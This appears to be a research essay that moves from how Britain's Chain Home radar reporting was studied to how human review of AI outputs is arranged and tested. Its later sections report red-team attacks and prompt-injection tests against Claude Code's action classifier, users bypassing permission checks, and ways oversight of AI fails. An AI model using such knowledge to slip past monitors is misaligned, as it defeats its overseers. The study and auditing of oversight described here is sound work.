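Fighter Command sent up more squadrons to meet the raid, which appeared on the radar as more enemies. According to Black, 116 aircraft took off in all. Two Spitfire pilots, John Freeborn and Vincent Byrne, mistook a pair of Hurricanes for German fighters and shot them down, killing Pilot Officer Montagu Hulton-Harrop.

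Someone should have repaired the fault at Canewdon earlier in 1939, but nobody detected it until a week after the incident. A routine equipment check would have found it. Operators also normally used the reflectors behind the aerials to tell front from back, as Neale explains on The Radar Pages. Black does not explain why using the reflectors failed to expose the mistake, but this method may have relied on the broken part. British fighters must also have flown behind the stations in the summer exercises, so either the block on signals from behind was working then or the scientists missed the problem.

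The broken block was one of several causes. IFF was badly behind schedule, so operators had no reliable way to recognise the Hurricanes. The Spitfires' leader, Adolf Malan, had ordered the attack and later testified that he had called it off by radio, but none of his pilots heard the call. A device that sent out a fighter's position signal cut off its radio for 14 seconds in every minute, and Black suggests that this interrupted the call. He considers this "highly likely" if Malan's aircraft had the device and it was switched on. That seems too strong, since a brief call at a random moment would overlap with the signal only about a quarter of the time.

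A court martial acquitted Freeborn and Byrne after hearing evidence that seems to have focused on whether they should have recognised the Hurricanes. If this had been the only inquiry, Canewdon could have gone on reporting British fighters as German raids. Studying only the people can therefore be as misleading as studying only the equipment.

### How good is the evidence?

Most of these findings come from one book that relies mainly on the research sections' own accounts, so the scientists were largely describing their own successes. They may also have misunderstood what was happening around them. William Thomas writes in his 2015 INFORMS article that the people involved in the origins of operational research "only hazily" saw and understood the historical dynamics. But the Air Ministry history also reports that the counters never changed, estimates of numbers stayed poor and IFF remained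 weak, and its openness about these failures makes the rest of the account more believable.

None of these accounts compares stations that followed the scientists' advice with similar stations that did not. The RAF was also getting new equipment and more experienced crews, so the chain would probably have improved anyway. The unused radar plots at Pearl Harbor are the closest comparison. They are good evidence that radar needs an effective reporting system, but not that scientists have to study the operators to create one.

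The findings are most convincing where the fault and the remedy are easy to understand. No controlled trial is needed to show that staff must be able to read the symbols on a map. The benefits of commissioning the filterers, or of the daily hour of maintenance, are much less certain without before-and-after figures.

*Making vision into power* (Judkins, 2008), a thesis on how Britain acquired its radar-based air defences, provides some independent support. Judkins concludes that the human elements of the system were critically important in the Battle of Britain. He also argues that earlier accounts of the night bombing that followed blamed fighters' radar sets too much. In his view, the greater needs were accurate ground radar, better selection and training of pilots and operators, and enough maintenance staff and test equipment.

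Judkins also finds that some of the most important south coast radars performed below their best in the Battle of Britain "for trivial reasons". By then scientists had been studying the chain for at least two years without removing all of its simple faults.

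## What were the steps of the method, and what did it depend on?

Neither the Air Ministry history nor the other accounts of Chain Home contain a manual for the method, so anyone copying it has to reconstruct it from what the teams did. The closest things to written instructions are two later notes. Blackett wrote one in 1941 on how scientists should work at a command headquarters, and Larnder, who had moved to Coastal Command, wrote the other in June 1943 on how they should report their findings. INFORMS also lists a 1943 paper by Blackett on methodology, and notes that many of Fighter Command's original reports are in the National Archives at Kew.

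The pioneers might have objected to a list of steps. In *The heuristics of war*, William Thomas (2007) finds that Blackett and the American physicist Philip Morse both saw science as a creative act that relied on skill and judgement. Fighter Command's section employed several botanists, a mineralogist and graduates in English and geography, so the work can't have depended on the techniques of one discipline. It also needed little mathematics. In his 2015 article, Thomas describes wartime operational research as largely gathering evidence to see whether tactics and practices needed rethinking.

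### The steps

The seven steps below combine the work of several teams over about five years. None of the accounts describes a single study that included all seven steps.

1. Watch real operations. Early in the war the scientists kept a continuous watch in the filter room, and had to take on more civilians because the original team was too small to do it. Blackett thought that merely collecting the facts was of "enormous importance", since commanders' staffs often did not know what their operations were achieving.

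2. Follow a report through every stage, from the echo to the fighter. Before the Battle of Britain the scientists analysed a number of German flights over the country in this way, looking for weak links in the reporting system.

3. Compare the report with a known truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer. Test flights were the best source. In wartime the Observer Corps, the airfields and the fighter pilots supplied some of the answers, but interceptions were a lopsided test. Pilots who found a bomber confirmed its reported height, while pilots who found nothing could not tell whether the height was wrong or the bomber had turned away.

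4. Measure the accuracy and capacity of each stage. The tests of operators, tellers and plotters in 1940 did this for capacity. From late 1940 the section also analysed each night's fighting, counting the sorties, the attempted interceptions, the detections on the fighters' own radar, the sightings and the combats. The largest drop between two of these numbers showed where most interceptions were failing.

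5. Separate operator error from equipment error. The history does not explain how the scientists in the filter room did this. An obvious way is to put a skilled operator on the suspect set. If the readings improve, the crew was probably at fault, and if they don't, the set probably was.

6. Change the weakest stage. Larnder advised that a report meant to provoke action should estimate the return to be expected from it, which gave the commander a reason to act and gave the scientists a prediction to check.

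7. Measure again. Larnder's list of reasons for writing a report includes confirming that a command's measures "are, or are not, yielding the results expected".

The two kinds of error could be hard to separate even after years of practice. In July 1943 scientists at all the fighter Groups checked how well a new version of the identification device IFF worked in service. They could never trace the failures to a single cause. Sometimes the set in the aircraft was faulty, but equally often the aircrew had not switched it on or monitored it, and radar operators on the ground missed responses.

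Measuring again could also mislead if the numbers were small. Blackett gave the example of a weapon A that a technical department calculates to be 50 per cent more efficient than a weapon B. In operations, A then scores two successes and B scores four. This does not prove that B is better. Blackett did not give the calculation, but if crews use both weapons equally often and A really is 50 per cent better, each success has a 60 per cent chance of coming from A. The chance that A gets two or fewer of the six successes is then about 18 per cent.

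The history has few before-and-after figures for the radar chain but some for air combat. The section analysed thousands of films from fighters' gun cameras and used them to help train pilots. The share of combats that destroyed the enemy aircraft rose from 15 per cent in 1942 to 50 per cent in 1944. Aircraft and weapons improved over the same period, so training cannot account for the whole increase.

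Later civilian work followed the same cycle. Miser (1980), in *Operations Research and Systems Analysis*, describes a study of blood supplies on Long Island, where hospitals had been ordering defensively and letting much of their stock expire. The analysts learned how the system worked, modelled it, changed the deliveries and measured the results. Wastage fell by 80 per cent and delivery costs by 64 per cent.

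### Two models of a chain

Two simple mathematical models of the reporting chain explain why it made sense to measure every stage and work on the weakest, though the Air Ministry history does not include a model of this kind.

One model is about accuracy. Suppose a report passes through *n* stages, and the first handles it correctly with probability *p*₁, the next with probability *p*₂, and so on. If the stages fail independently, so that a failure at one gives no information about the others, the chance that the report survives intact is

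*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If five stages are each right 95 per cent of the time, only 77 per cent of reports come through all five correctly. If one of the stages is right only 70 per cent of the time, that figure falls to 57 per cent. Making one of the good stages perfect would raise it to 60 per cent, whereas improving the weak stage to 85 per cent would raise it to 69 per cent.

Anyone who tests the stages separately and then multiplies the results has to assume that the stages are independent. Scientists who follow the same cases through every stage do not need that assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 night sorties led to 100 attempted interceptions, 40 radar detections, 10 sightings and 6 combats. The success rates at the four stages are 50, 40, 25 and 60 per cent. They multiply to exactly the overall rate of 3 per cent, or 6 out of 200, because each rate counts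 only the sorties that got through the previous stage.

Multiplying the stages' success rates fails when the same cause affects several stages at once. A mass raid overloaded the operator, the teller and the filterer together. Suppose two stages each handle 98 per cent of reports correctly in quiet hours but only 60 per cent in mass raids, and a fifth of all reports come from mass raids. Each stage is right about 90 per cent of the time on average, so multiplying the averages suggests that 82 per cent of reports get through both correctly. The true overall figure of 84 per cent looks reassuring, but it falls to 36 per cent during mass raids.

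The error is more dangerous when two stages are meant to back each other up, because checks that fail under the same conditions provide much less protection than their separate scores suggest. Suppose two stations cover the same stretch of sea, and each misses 2 per cent of aircraft in quiet hours and 40 per cent in mass raids. If a fifth of the aircraft come in mass raids, each station misses just under 10 per cent overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same aircraft about 0.9 per cent of the time. Because both do worse in mass raids, they would both miss it 3.2 per cent of the time, three and a half times as often.

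Independence also fails when a later stage can repair an earlier mistake, but in this case the effect is to improve accuracy. Filterers made such repairs when they ignored a bad bearing or rang the station back. If an operator is right 80 per cent of the time, and the filterer preserves 95 per cent of the correct reports and repairs half of the wrong ones, 86 per cent come out right. Multiplying 80 per cent by 95 per cent would give only 76. A study would need to score both the operator's reports and the finished tracks to measure how much the filterer contributed.

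The other model is about capacity. If the stages can handle *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ reports a minute, the chain as a whole can handle

*T* = the smallest of *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ

Once the slowest stage improves, another one sets the limit, which is a good reason to measure again before making the next change.

Delays begin before a chain reaches this limit, because reports do not arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and varying handling times, a report spends an average of 1/(*c* − *a*) minutes at a stage that can handle *c* reports a minute and receives *a*. A teller who can pass on four reports a minute and receives three will hold each one for an average of one minute. If 3.8 arrive a minute, the average rises to five minutes, and a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers almost 17 miles in that time. Telephone engineers had long used calculations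 of this kind, but according to Thomas's 2015 article, operational researchers adopted queueing theory only after the war, so the scientists of 1940 may have had to learn about such delays by observing them.

A change that raises capacity can reduce accuracy. Dividing the filtering among several rooms relieved the congestion at Stanmore but created new boundaries where staff could lose track of a raid, so the scientists also had to organise liaison between the rooms.

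### What made it possible

The RAF could order an aircraft to fly a set course and then compare its radar crews' reports with that course. The scientists could do this whenever they could get an aircraft and a pilot. Without these test flights, they could have shown that two stations disagreed, but not which one was wrong.

Station crews also heard about their mistakes quickly. The scientists helped compile an informal report on each day's activity, with comments on individual stations, criticism where necessary and, after an enemy raid, the results of the fighters' action. During the night watch, the filter officer dictated it by telephone to groups of stations. An operator could therefore learn within about a day whether her plots had helped, while she still remembered them. A copy went to the Director of Communications Development at the Air Ministry, whose department was responsible for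 new radio equipment.

The people in charge wanted the work. Williams's team was so useful in the filter room during the 1939 exercises that Dowding asked for a permanent section at Stanmore. Keith Park, then Dowding's senior staff officer, pressed Bawdsey to release Roberts's team as well. One of Watson-Watt's criteria for operational research was a request from those responsible for the operations. Such a request mattered because staff officers made the decisions. The scientists advised them and rarely if ever had the power to order a change.

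Placing civilians in an operational headquarters was unusual, and the Air Ministry history gives three reasons for it:

- Hardly anyone else understood radar. Apart from two or three RAF officers, the only people who knew much about it were the civilians at Bawdsey.
- Scientifically trained civilians were better placed to analyse results, if only because the RAF's technical officers were more interested in the equipment itself than in the wider implications of using it.
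- The scientists could tell their colleagues at Bawdsey what was happening in service, which would help in designing the next radar devices.

The first reason was temporary, because the RAF soon trained its own experts. The other two would apply to any new technology whose designers and users work in different places.

At first Bawdsey continued to administer the section. By the end of 1940 it came nominally under the Air Ministry, but Sholto Douglas, Dowding's successor, insisted that it answer to him for its work. The other commands adopted the same arrangement. The head of a section was usually junior in rank to the heads of the air staff branches, but as the commander's scientific adviser he could see the commander whenever he needed to.

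The method also seems to have depended on being physically close to operations. In 1943 Fighter Command's section moved from Stanmore to Garston, away from the operations and intelligence branches, and according to the history its work "soon fell below standard". This suggests that the move harmed the work, but the history gives no measure of the decline, and the section also changed leaders that year when Larnder left for Coastal Command. At Coastal Command, scientists were absent from the meeting where a 600-pound bomb was chosen to replace the depth charge, which the history calls "almost certainly a mistake".

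Scientists who worked closely with a commander risked becoming reluctant to criticise him. Larnder compared a section's position to that of a court jester, who could say things that nobody else could. He allowed forceful criticism in drafts that only the command would see, but advised attaching comments from the branches concerned before a report went to a senior officer. Reports for outside readers normally needed a covering letter from the air staff. This arrangement protected candour inside the command but let the command influence what outsiders were told.

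The protection did not always work. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who served in Bomber Command's section, told Web of Stories that its head, Basil Dickins, who had also worked on the Biggin Hill trials, was "useless" because he never said anything that the commander, Arthur Harris, did not want to hear. Dyson's judgement is harsh and he gave it long afterwards, and Harris wrote that the section had been of great value. But if Dyson is right, we would expect Harris to praise the section, because he heard only good news from it. The method probably needs a commander to request the study, but it also needs scientists who are willing to report bad results.

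### Related methods

The Chain Home studies borrowed from **time-and-motion study**, in which an observer breaks a job into small movements and times them to find a faster way to do it. The capacity tests of 1940 were similar. The resemblance was closer in July 1943, when a party from Fighter Command's section joined a Mosquito squadron at Hunsdon and noted every quarter of an hour what each maintenance man was doing. This kind of study gives more detail about how people spend their time, but it is less useful for finding wrong information, because a teller who quickly passed on the wrong positions would score well. After the war, according to Thomas, many people expected operational research to absorb time-and-motion study.

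Laboratory psychology could explain particular errors better than field observation could. When the Cambridge psychologists tested how quickly people read map grids, they could change the symbols while keeping everything else the same, which was impossible in a working operations room, and then design a better symbol. But a laboratory test of reading could not show whether misread symbols caused more failed interceptions than errors in height did. The scientists at Fighter Command therefore needed field observations to decide which problem to work on, and then needed the laboratory to help solve it.

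The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen later extended the analysis. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he argues that analysts should model what shapes people's behaviour instead of treating accidents mainly as departures from a correct sequence of actions. These influences include the constraints of the work, the limits of acceptable performance and the ways people adapt to change. An operator who skips a check under pressure may be adapting sensibly to her workload, and training her to follow the procedure will not help for long if the workload stays the same.

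Rasmussen also included the managers, regulators and legislators above the operators. The Chain Home scientists sometimes worked at this level, as when they persuaded the RAF to commission filterers, but they mostly studied the people who handled reports. Because they answered to Dowding, they were also badly placed to criticise the planning failure that Ray describes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies Rasmussen's levels to human oversight of AI, placing the reviewer within a system of staff, management, organisations, regulators and government.

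**STAMP** (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of accidents that the engineer Nancy Leveson sets out in *Engineering a Safer World*. Slides published by the International Council on Systems Engineering summarise it as treating safety as "a control problem, not a failure problem". A controller, which may be a person or a machine, acts on a process and uses feedback to maintain a model of what the process is doing. Accidents often happen when this model is wrong. At Barking Creek, sending up more fighters would have been the right response to a real raid, but there was no raid, and the feedback from the radar strengthened the controllers' mistaken belief that there was one.

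The associated method of analysis is **STPA** (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and John Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for using it, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lays out its four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios in which those actions could occur. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four types of unsafe action, all of which are easy to imagine on Chain Home.

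| Type of unsafe control action | Possible example on Chain Home |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to give a necessary order | No fighters take off because nobody has reported a low-flying bomber |
| Someone gives an unsafe order | A controller sends fighters to attack British aircraft |
| Someone gives an order too early or too late | Fighters take off after the bombers have passed |
| Someone stops an action too soon or continues it too long | A controller keeps fighters on a course after the bombers have turned |

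STPA can reveal faults that multiplying the stage probabilities would miss, because every stage can do its own job correctly while a necessary job is missing. Thomas (2024) notes in *STPA Introduction* that diagrams that simply divide a system into its functions do not help an analyst notice a missing function. Roberts found such a gap, in the tracking of raids between rooms, by analysing an exercise, whereas STPA is meant to find these gaps in advance.

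Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which deals with algorithms in the public sector, includes an example scenario in which a human safeguard breaks down under operational pressure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that orders with the wrong timing or duration could be especially hard to handle, because an AI system may act much faster than the people controlling it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a rule that oversight must always match the model's actual capabilities, and that if the model outgrows its oversight, someone must either strengthen the oversight or restrict the model.

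These analyses identify ways oversight could fail, but measuring how often it does requires observing the working system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes feeding the results of model evaluations into the analysis, and measurements of the people checking the model could be used in the same way. The broken block at Canewdon shows why both analysis and observation are useful. Before the war, an STPA team could have asked what would happen if a station mistook aircraft behind it for aircraft in front. A test flight would have exposed the fault only if it had passed inland of the station while the block was broken, but it would also have shown whether the operators noticed.

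## How is human review of AI outputs arranged and checked today?

Anyone who wanted to repeat the Chain Home studies on AI would first have to find out who checks what, and when. As of late 2026, organisations use four main arrangements, and often combine them:

- Approval of every output: nothing takes effect until a person agrees to it.
- Review of selected cases: a rule or a second AI picks out some outputs for a person to check, and the rest take effect at once.
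- Monitoring with the power to stop: the AI acts without asking, while a person watches and can interrupt it.
- Later sampling: a person checks some of the outputs after they have taken effect.

Approving everything sounds safest, but it is expensive. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs a day, 20 of them wrong, and each check takes three minutes. Checking them all takes 50 hours of work a day. If the reviewers catch three-quarters of the wrong outputs they see, they stop 15 of the 20. Now suppose a rule sends only the 100 most suspicious outputs to a reviewer, and 12 of the wrong ones are among them. The work falls to five hours, but an equally good reviewer stops only nine errors. In general:

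share of errors stopped = share of errors selected × hit rate

The hit rate is the share of the wrong outputs a reviewer sees that they flag. With this selection rule, even a perfect reviewer could stop only 12 of the 20 errors. If the reviewer instead checked a random sample of 100 outputs afterwards, it would contain about two errors. It would be too late to stop them, but finding them might prevent similar ones.

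These invented numbers are based on the assumption that reviewers are equally careful under every arrangement. A reviewer who has to approve hundreds of outputs a day may check each one less thoroughly, so requiring approval for every output could work less well than calculated.

Selection is one stage of the review chain, which runs from an AI's output to its effect. Someone must also show the output to the reviewer, who judges it and then corrects it or passes the problem on.

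### A developer supervising a software agent

A software agent is an AI program that plans and carries out programming tasks, editing files and running commands as it works. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers therefore have to review the agent's actions as well as its code.

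Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers set limits and planned the work with the AI agent before it started, sometimes watched it work, and reviewed the result. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings.

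The settings also determine which actions a developer sees before they happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have used an automated classifier since August. It checks each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, so users in effect review selected cases instead of approving every request. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program can go back to asking for approval.

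Many users had already done this for themselves. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. An organisation that believes its developers approve every action may therefore be wrong, and would have to check each developer's settings to find out.

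Developers probably vary a great deal in how much independence they give their AI agents. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about this in August and September 2026, covering 11 kinds of work from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in the answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2 per cent. So two colleagues could give the same risky task very different amounts of review.

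Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Anthropic believes many of them approve by reflex, which may be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a developer who refuses 30 of the 1,000 has approved 97 per cent, whether those 30 include all of the dangerous requests or none.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than routine commands. But a developer may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, whereas few people have a preference about a routine command.

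The survey gives some support to Anthropic's interpretation. Sixty-four per cent of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files, and 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An auditor who finds that developers review code well therefore cannot assume that they also check actions well. However, the figures are self-reported, and a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar and harmless.

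Developers can also watch the agent as it works, though many do not. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working on their own tasks for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised the agent. They identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating the instructions for future tasks. They counted waiting as a separate stage because developers often left the agent running and did something else.

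The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also rarely watched their agents, though they mostly gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. People may overstate how attentive they are, and the three groups used different agents for different work, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

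Users seem to supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users let about 20 per cent of sessions run with every action approved automatically, while users with around 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

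If so, experienced users still oversee agents, but they now do it by monitoring them with the power to stop them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for intervening, given by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. A developer who is monitoring the agent can often notice this in time, but a destructive command may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

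Once the agent has finished, the developer inspects the changed lines, runs tests or tries out the new feature. If something is wrong, they instruct the agent again or fix it themselves, and then have to repeat the review because the agent may have changed other parts of the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers took shortcuts, treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct, or the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Only 21 per cent of the developers in the survey relied on another developer to review the code.

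Even fewer, 20 per cent, logged or audited the agent's actions. Without a log, nobody can later find out which requests a developer should have refused. Williams's team at Bawdsey could redraw the radar tracks because it had the stations' reports.

A log would still not identify the dangerous requests. For that, an examiner needs cases where the right answer is already known, which the RAF's test flights supplied for radar. Anthropic created such cases with a seeded error, a known mistake placed in a reviewer's work. It had a research vendor show each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request, and they refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time. Unlike the 97 per cent approval rate, this figure measures the reviewers' performance, although the testers were working in a study environment rather than on their own projects.

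### Physicians reviewing prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state of Utah had authorised it to run a pilot of AI-powered prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes an AI that evaluates patients' symptoms and recommends acne medication without an in-person visit to a doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the possible harm before any physician looks at a case.

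Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review:

| Patients | What the physician does | What the physician can still change |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Can stop it before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Can correct the treatment, but the patient may have started it |
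| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Can correct the sampled cases and look for patterns |

The pilot therefore moves from having reviewers approve every output to having them check a sample later. Acne treatments are a fairly good candidate for this because a patient can usually stop using a cream after a few days.

The first 100 patients are not enough to show that the AI is safe. If it makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of cases, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake. For the first 500, that chance is under 1 per cent. The first two stages together would therefore almost certainly include at least one such mistake, but the physician would still have to notice it.

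The physician's decisions alone do not show how often that happens. Suppose the physician rejects two of the first 100 prescriptions. Perhaps two were wrong and the physician caught both, or four were wrong and the physician caught half. The pilot's records would look the same in either case. To tell the two cases apart, someone would need to find out independently which prescriptions were wrong, for example by having other physicians examine the same patients.

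An earlier Utah pilot, which allows an AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, raises a similar problem. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that a physician checks each renewal as it happens for the first 250 patients, and later for another 1,000. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead gives the threshold as the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random sampling of about 10 per cent. With ten drug classes, Dinsmore's version would require 2,500 approvals. An auditor would have to establish which account is correct before judging whether the company was following its own procedure.

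Random sampling can miss a repeated error for some time. If physicians review 10 per cent of renewals, the AI has to make the same mistake 22 times before there is a 90 per cent chance that the sample includes it at least once. If the physicians catch only half of the mistakes they see, the AI has to make it 45 times before there is the same chance that they catch it at least once. The reviewers' hit rate matters as much as the sample size, but a sample size is much easier to write into an agreement.

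Utah's medical board worried that Doctronic's AI would authorise prescription renewals without enough clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed to "100% Human Physician Review in Phase One", with a licensed physician approving each renewal before it went to a pharmacy. This answers the objection that no physician is involved, but it does not establish how many unsuitable renewals the physicians would catch.

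The state has some power over Nolla's procedures. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for the company for 12 months, but only for services provided as the company's proposal describes. The proposal and its safety protocol are part of the agreement. The state also says it is not endorsing the company's use of AI. Nolla would risk losing its exemption if it skipped the promised reviews, so there is good reason to check that they take place, but that check would not show how well the physicians perform them.

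### What researchers and the law ask for

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Susanne Gaube, Markus Langer, Tim Miller and colleagues, provides a framework for describing arrangements like these. It defines the aim of human oversight as sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The framework separates the task layer, where the AI and its users do the work, from the oversight layer, where people watch over that work. Each layer includes people, an organisation and usually some technology.

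The oversight layer often needs to be divided further. Under the framework, the Utah physician who approves a prescription would be doing real-time oversight. Someone who studied several weeks of cases and had the AI retrained would be doing systemic oversight, and a state official who enforced the agreement would be doing compliance oversight. Overseers at all these levels go through the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and then watching what happens next.

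The framework sets five conditions for this to work. The overseer must have the right information, notice the relevant parts, interpret them correctly, and have enough skill and authority to act. A suitable action must also be available. These conditions help to locate a fault. If a developer approves a harmful command because the prompt did not show which files it would delete, the developer lacked information, and the remedy is a better display. If the prompt listed the files but the developer did not understand why they mattered, training might help more. Fighter Command's scientists also had to locate the fault when a radar station sent bad reports.

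Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting all this, which they tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. But a completed template describes how oversight is supposed to work, so it can't show how often an overseer misses an error. The paper's definition sets a more demanding test, which is whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. Gaube and colleagues list the evaluation of oversight among the unsolved research problems.

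A proposal from the pharmaceutical industry comes closer to requiring evidence about reviewers. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) set out a method for validating AI agents in drug development. Companies first assess how risky a use would be without safeguards, then treat human review as a safeguard to be "validated as part of the workflow". A company therefore cannot call a use low-risk simply because a person will look at the results.

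The *VITAL* researchers also interviewed 18 experts, who stressed faults that arise when information passes between stages. When an AI system ranks hospitals for a clinical trial, one part may read the trial's requirements correctly and another may retrieve accurate enrolment figures. The ranking can still be misleading if data on the hospitals' current capacity is lost between parts. A reviewer who saw only a plausible ranking would have little chance of noticing the loss, much as the RAF's controllers could not see the conflicting counters behind a filtered track.

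The European Union has put human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for hiring and for some medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
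- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

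Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but nobody has to comply yet under an amendment that negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026. The amendment delays the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The law mostly describes what overseers must be able to do and sets no minimum hit rate. A company could produce a stop button, a manual and a training record without showing that any of its overseers had ever caught an error. The requirement that oversight be effective gives regulators grounds to ask for more. But Gaube and colleagues warn that compliance will be hard to test because the legal criteria are difficult to turn into something an examiner can measure.

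### What outsiders examine

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has tested the classifier that now checks actions in Claude Code. It spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and told Anthropic which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

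Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the AI that reads it. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running with the classifier. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded with the permission checks bypassed, so there were very few successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

More outside examination is due soon. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose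 their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

Financial auditors already distinguish between a control that is well designed and one that has worked over a period of time. For human review of AI, an auditor could examine the design by reading the procedure and interviewing staff. To test whether the review worked, the auditor would need cases where they knew the right answer and the reviewer did not.

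## How often do reviewers catch AI errors, and why do they miss them?

Researchers have created such cases by deciding in advance which of an AI's outputs would be wrong. In most of their recent experiments, reviewers missed a large share of the errors. The share depended on the kind of error, what they saw on the screen, and how they rated their own ability compared with the AI's.

### An AI that got steadily worse

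*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI malfunctioning. In the study, 48 people listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, aided by an AI's recommendation. Although the paper refers to all 48 as physicians, 18 were final-year medical students.

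The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation tests. They had actually set its recommendations by hand, so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as a clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten to 58 per cent in the last. There were only two possible answers, and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so participants were correct whenever they overruled it. They therefore caught 58 per cent of its errors, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

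They did not do especially well at the start either. The AI made only one mistake in the first block, so it would have scored 90 per cent alone. Each person made almost two on average, so they must have rejected nearly a tenth of the AI's correct recommendations.

Few people noticed the decline. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

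Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Researchers often propose this as a remedy for automation bias, because someone who has already formed a view should treat the AI's answer as new evidence rather than as a starting point. There was no sign that it helped. In the last block, this group scored 52 per cent, while the group that saw the recommendation first scored 65 per cent. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the difference could be due to chance.

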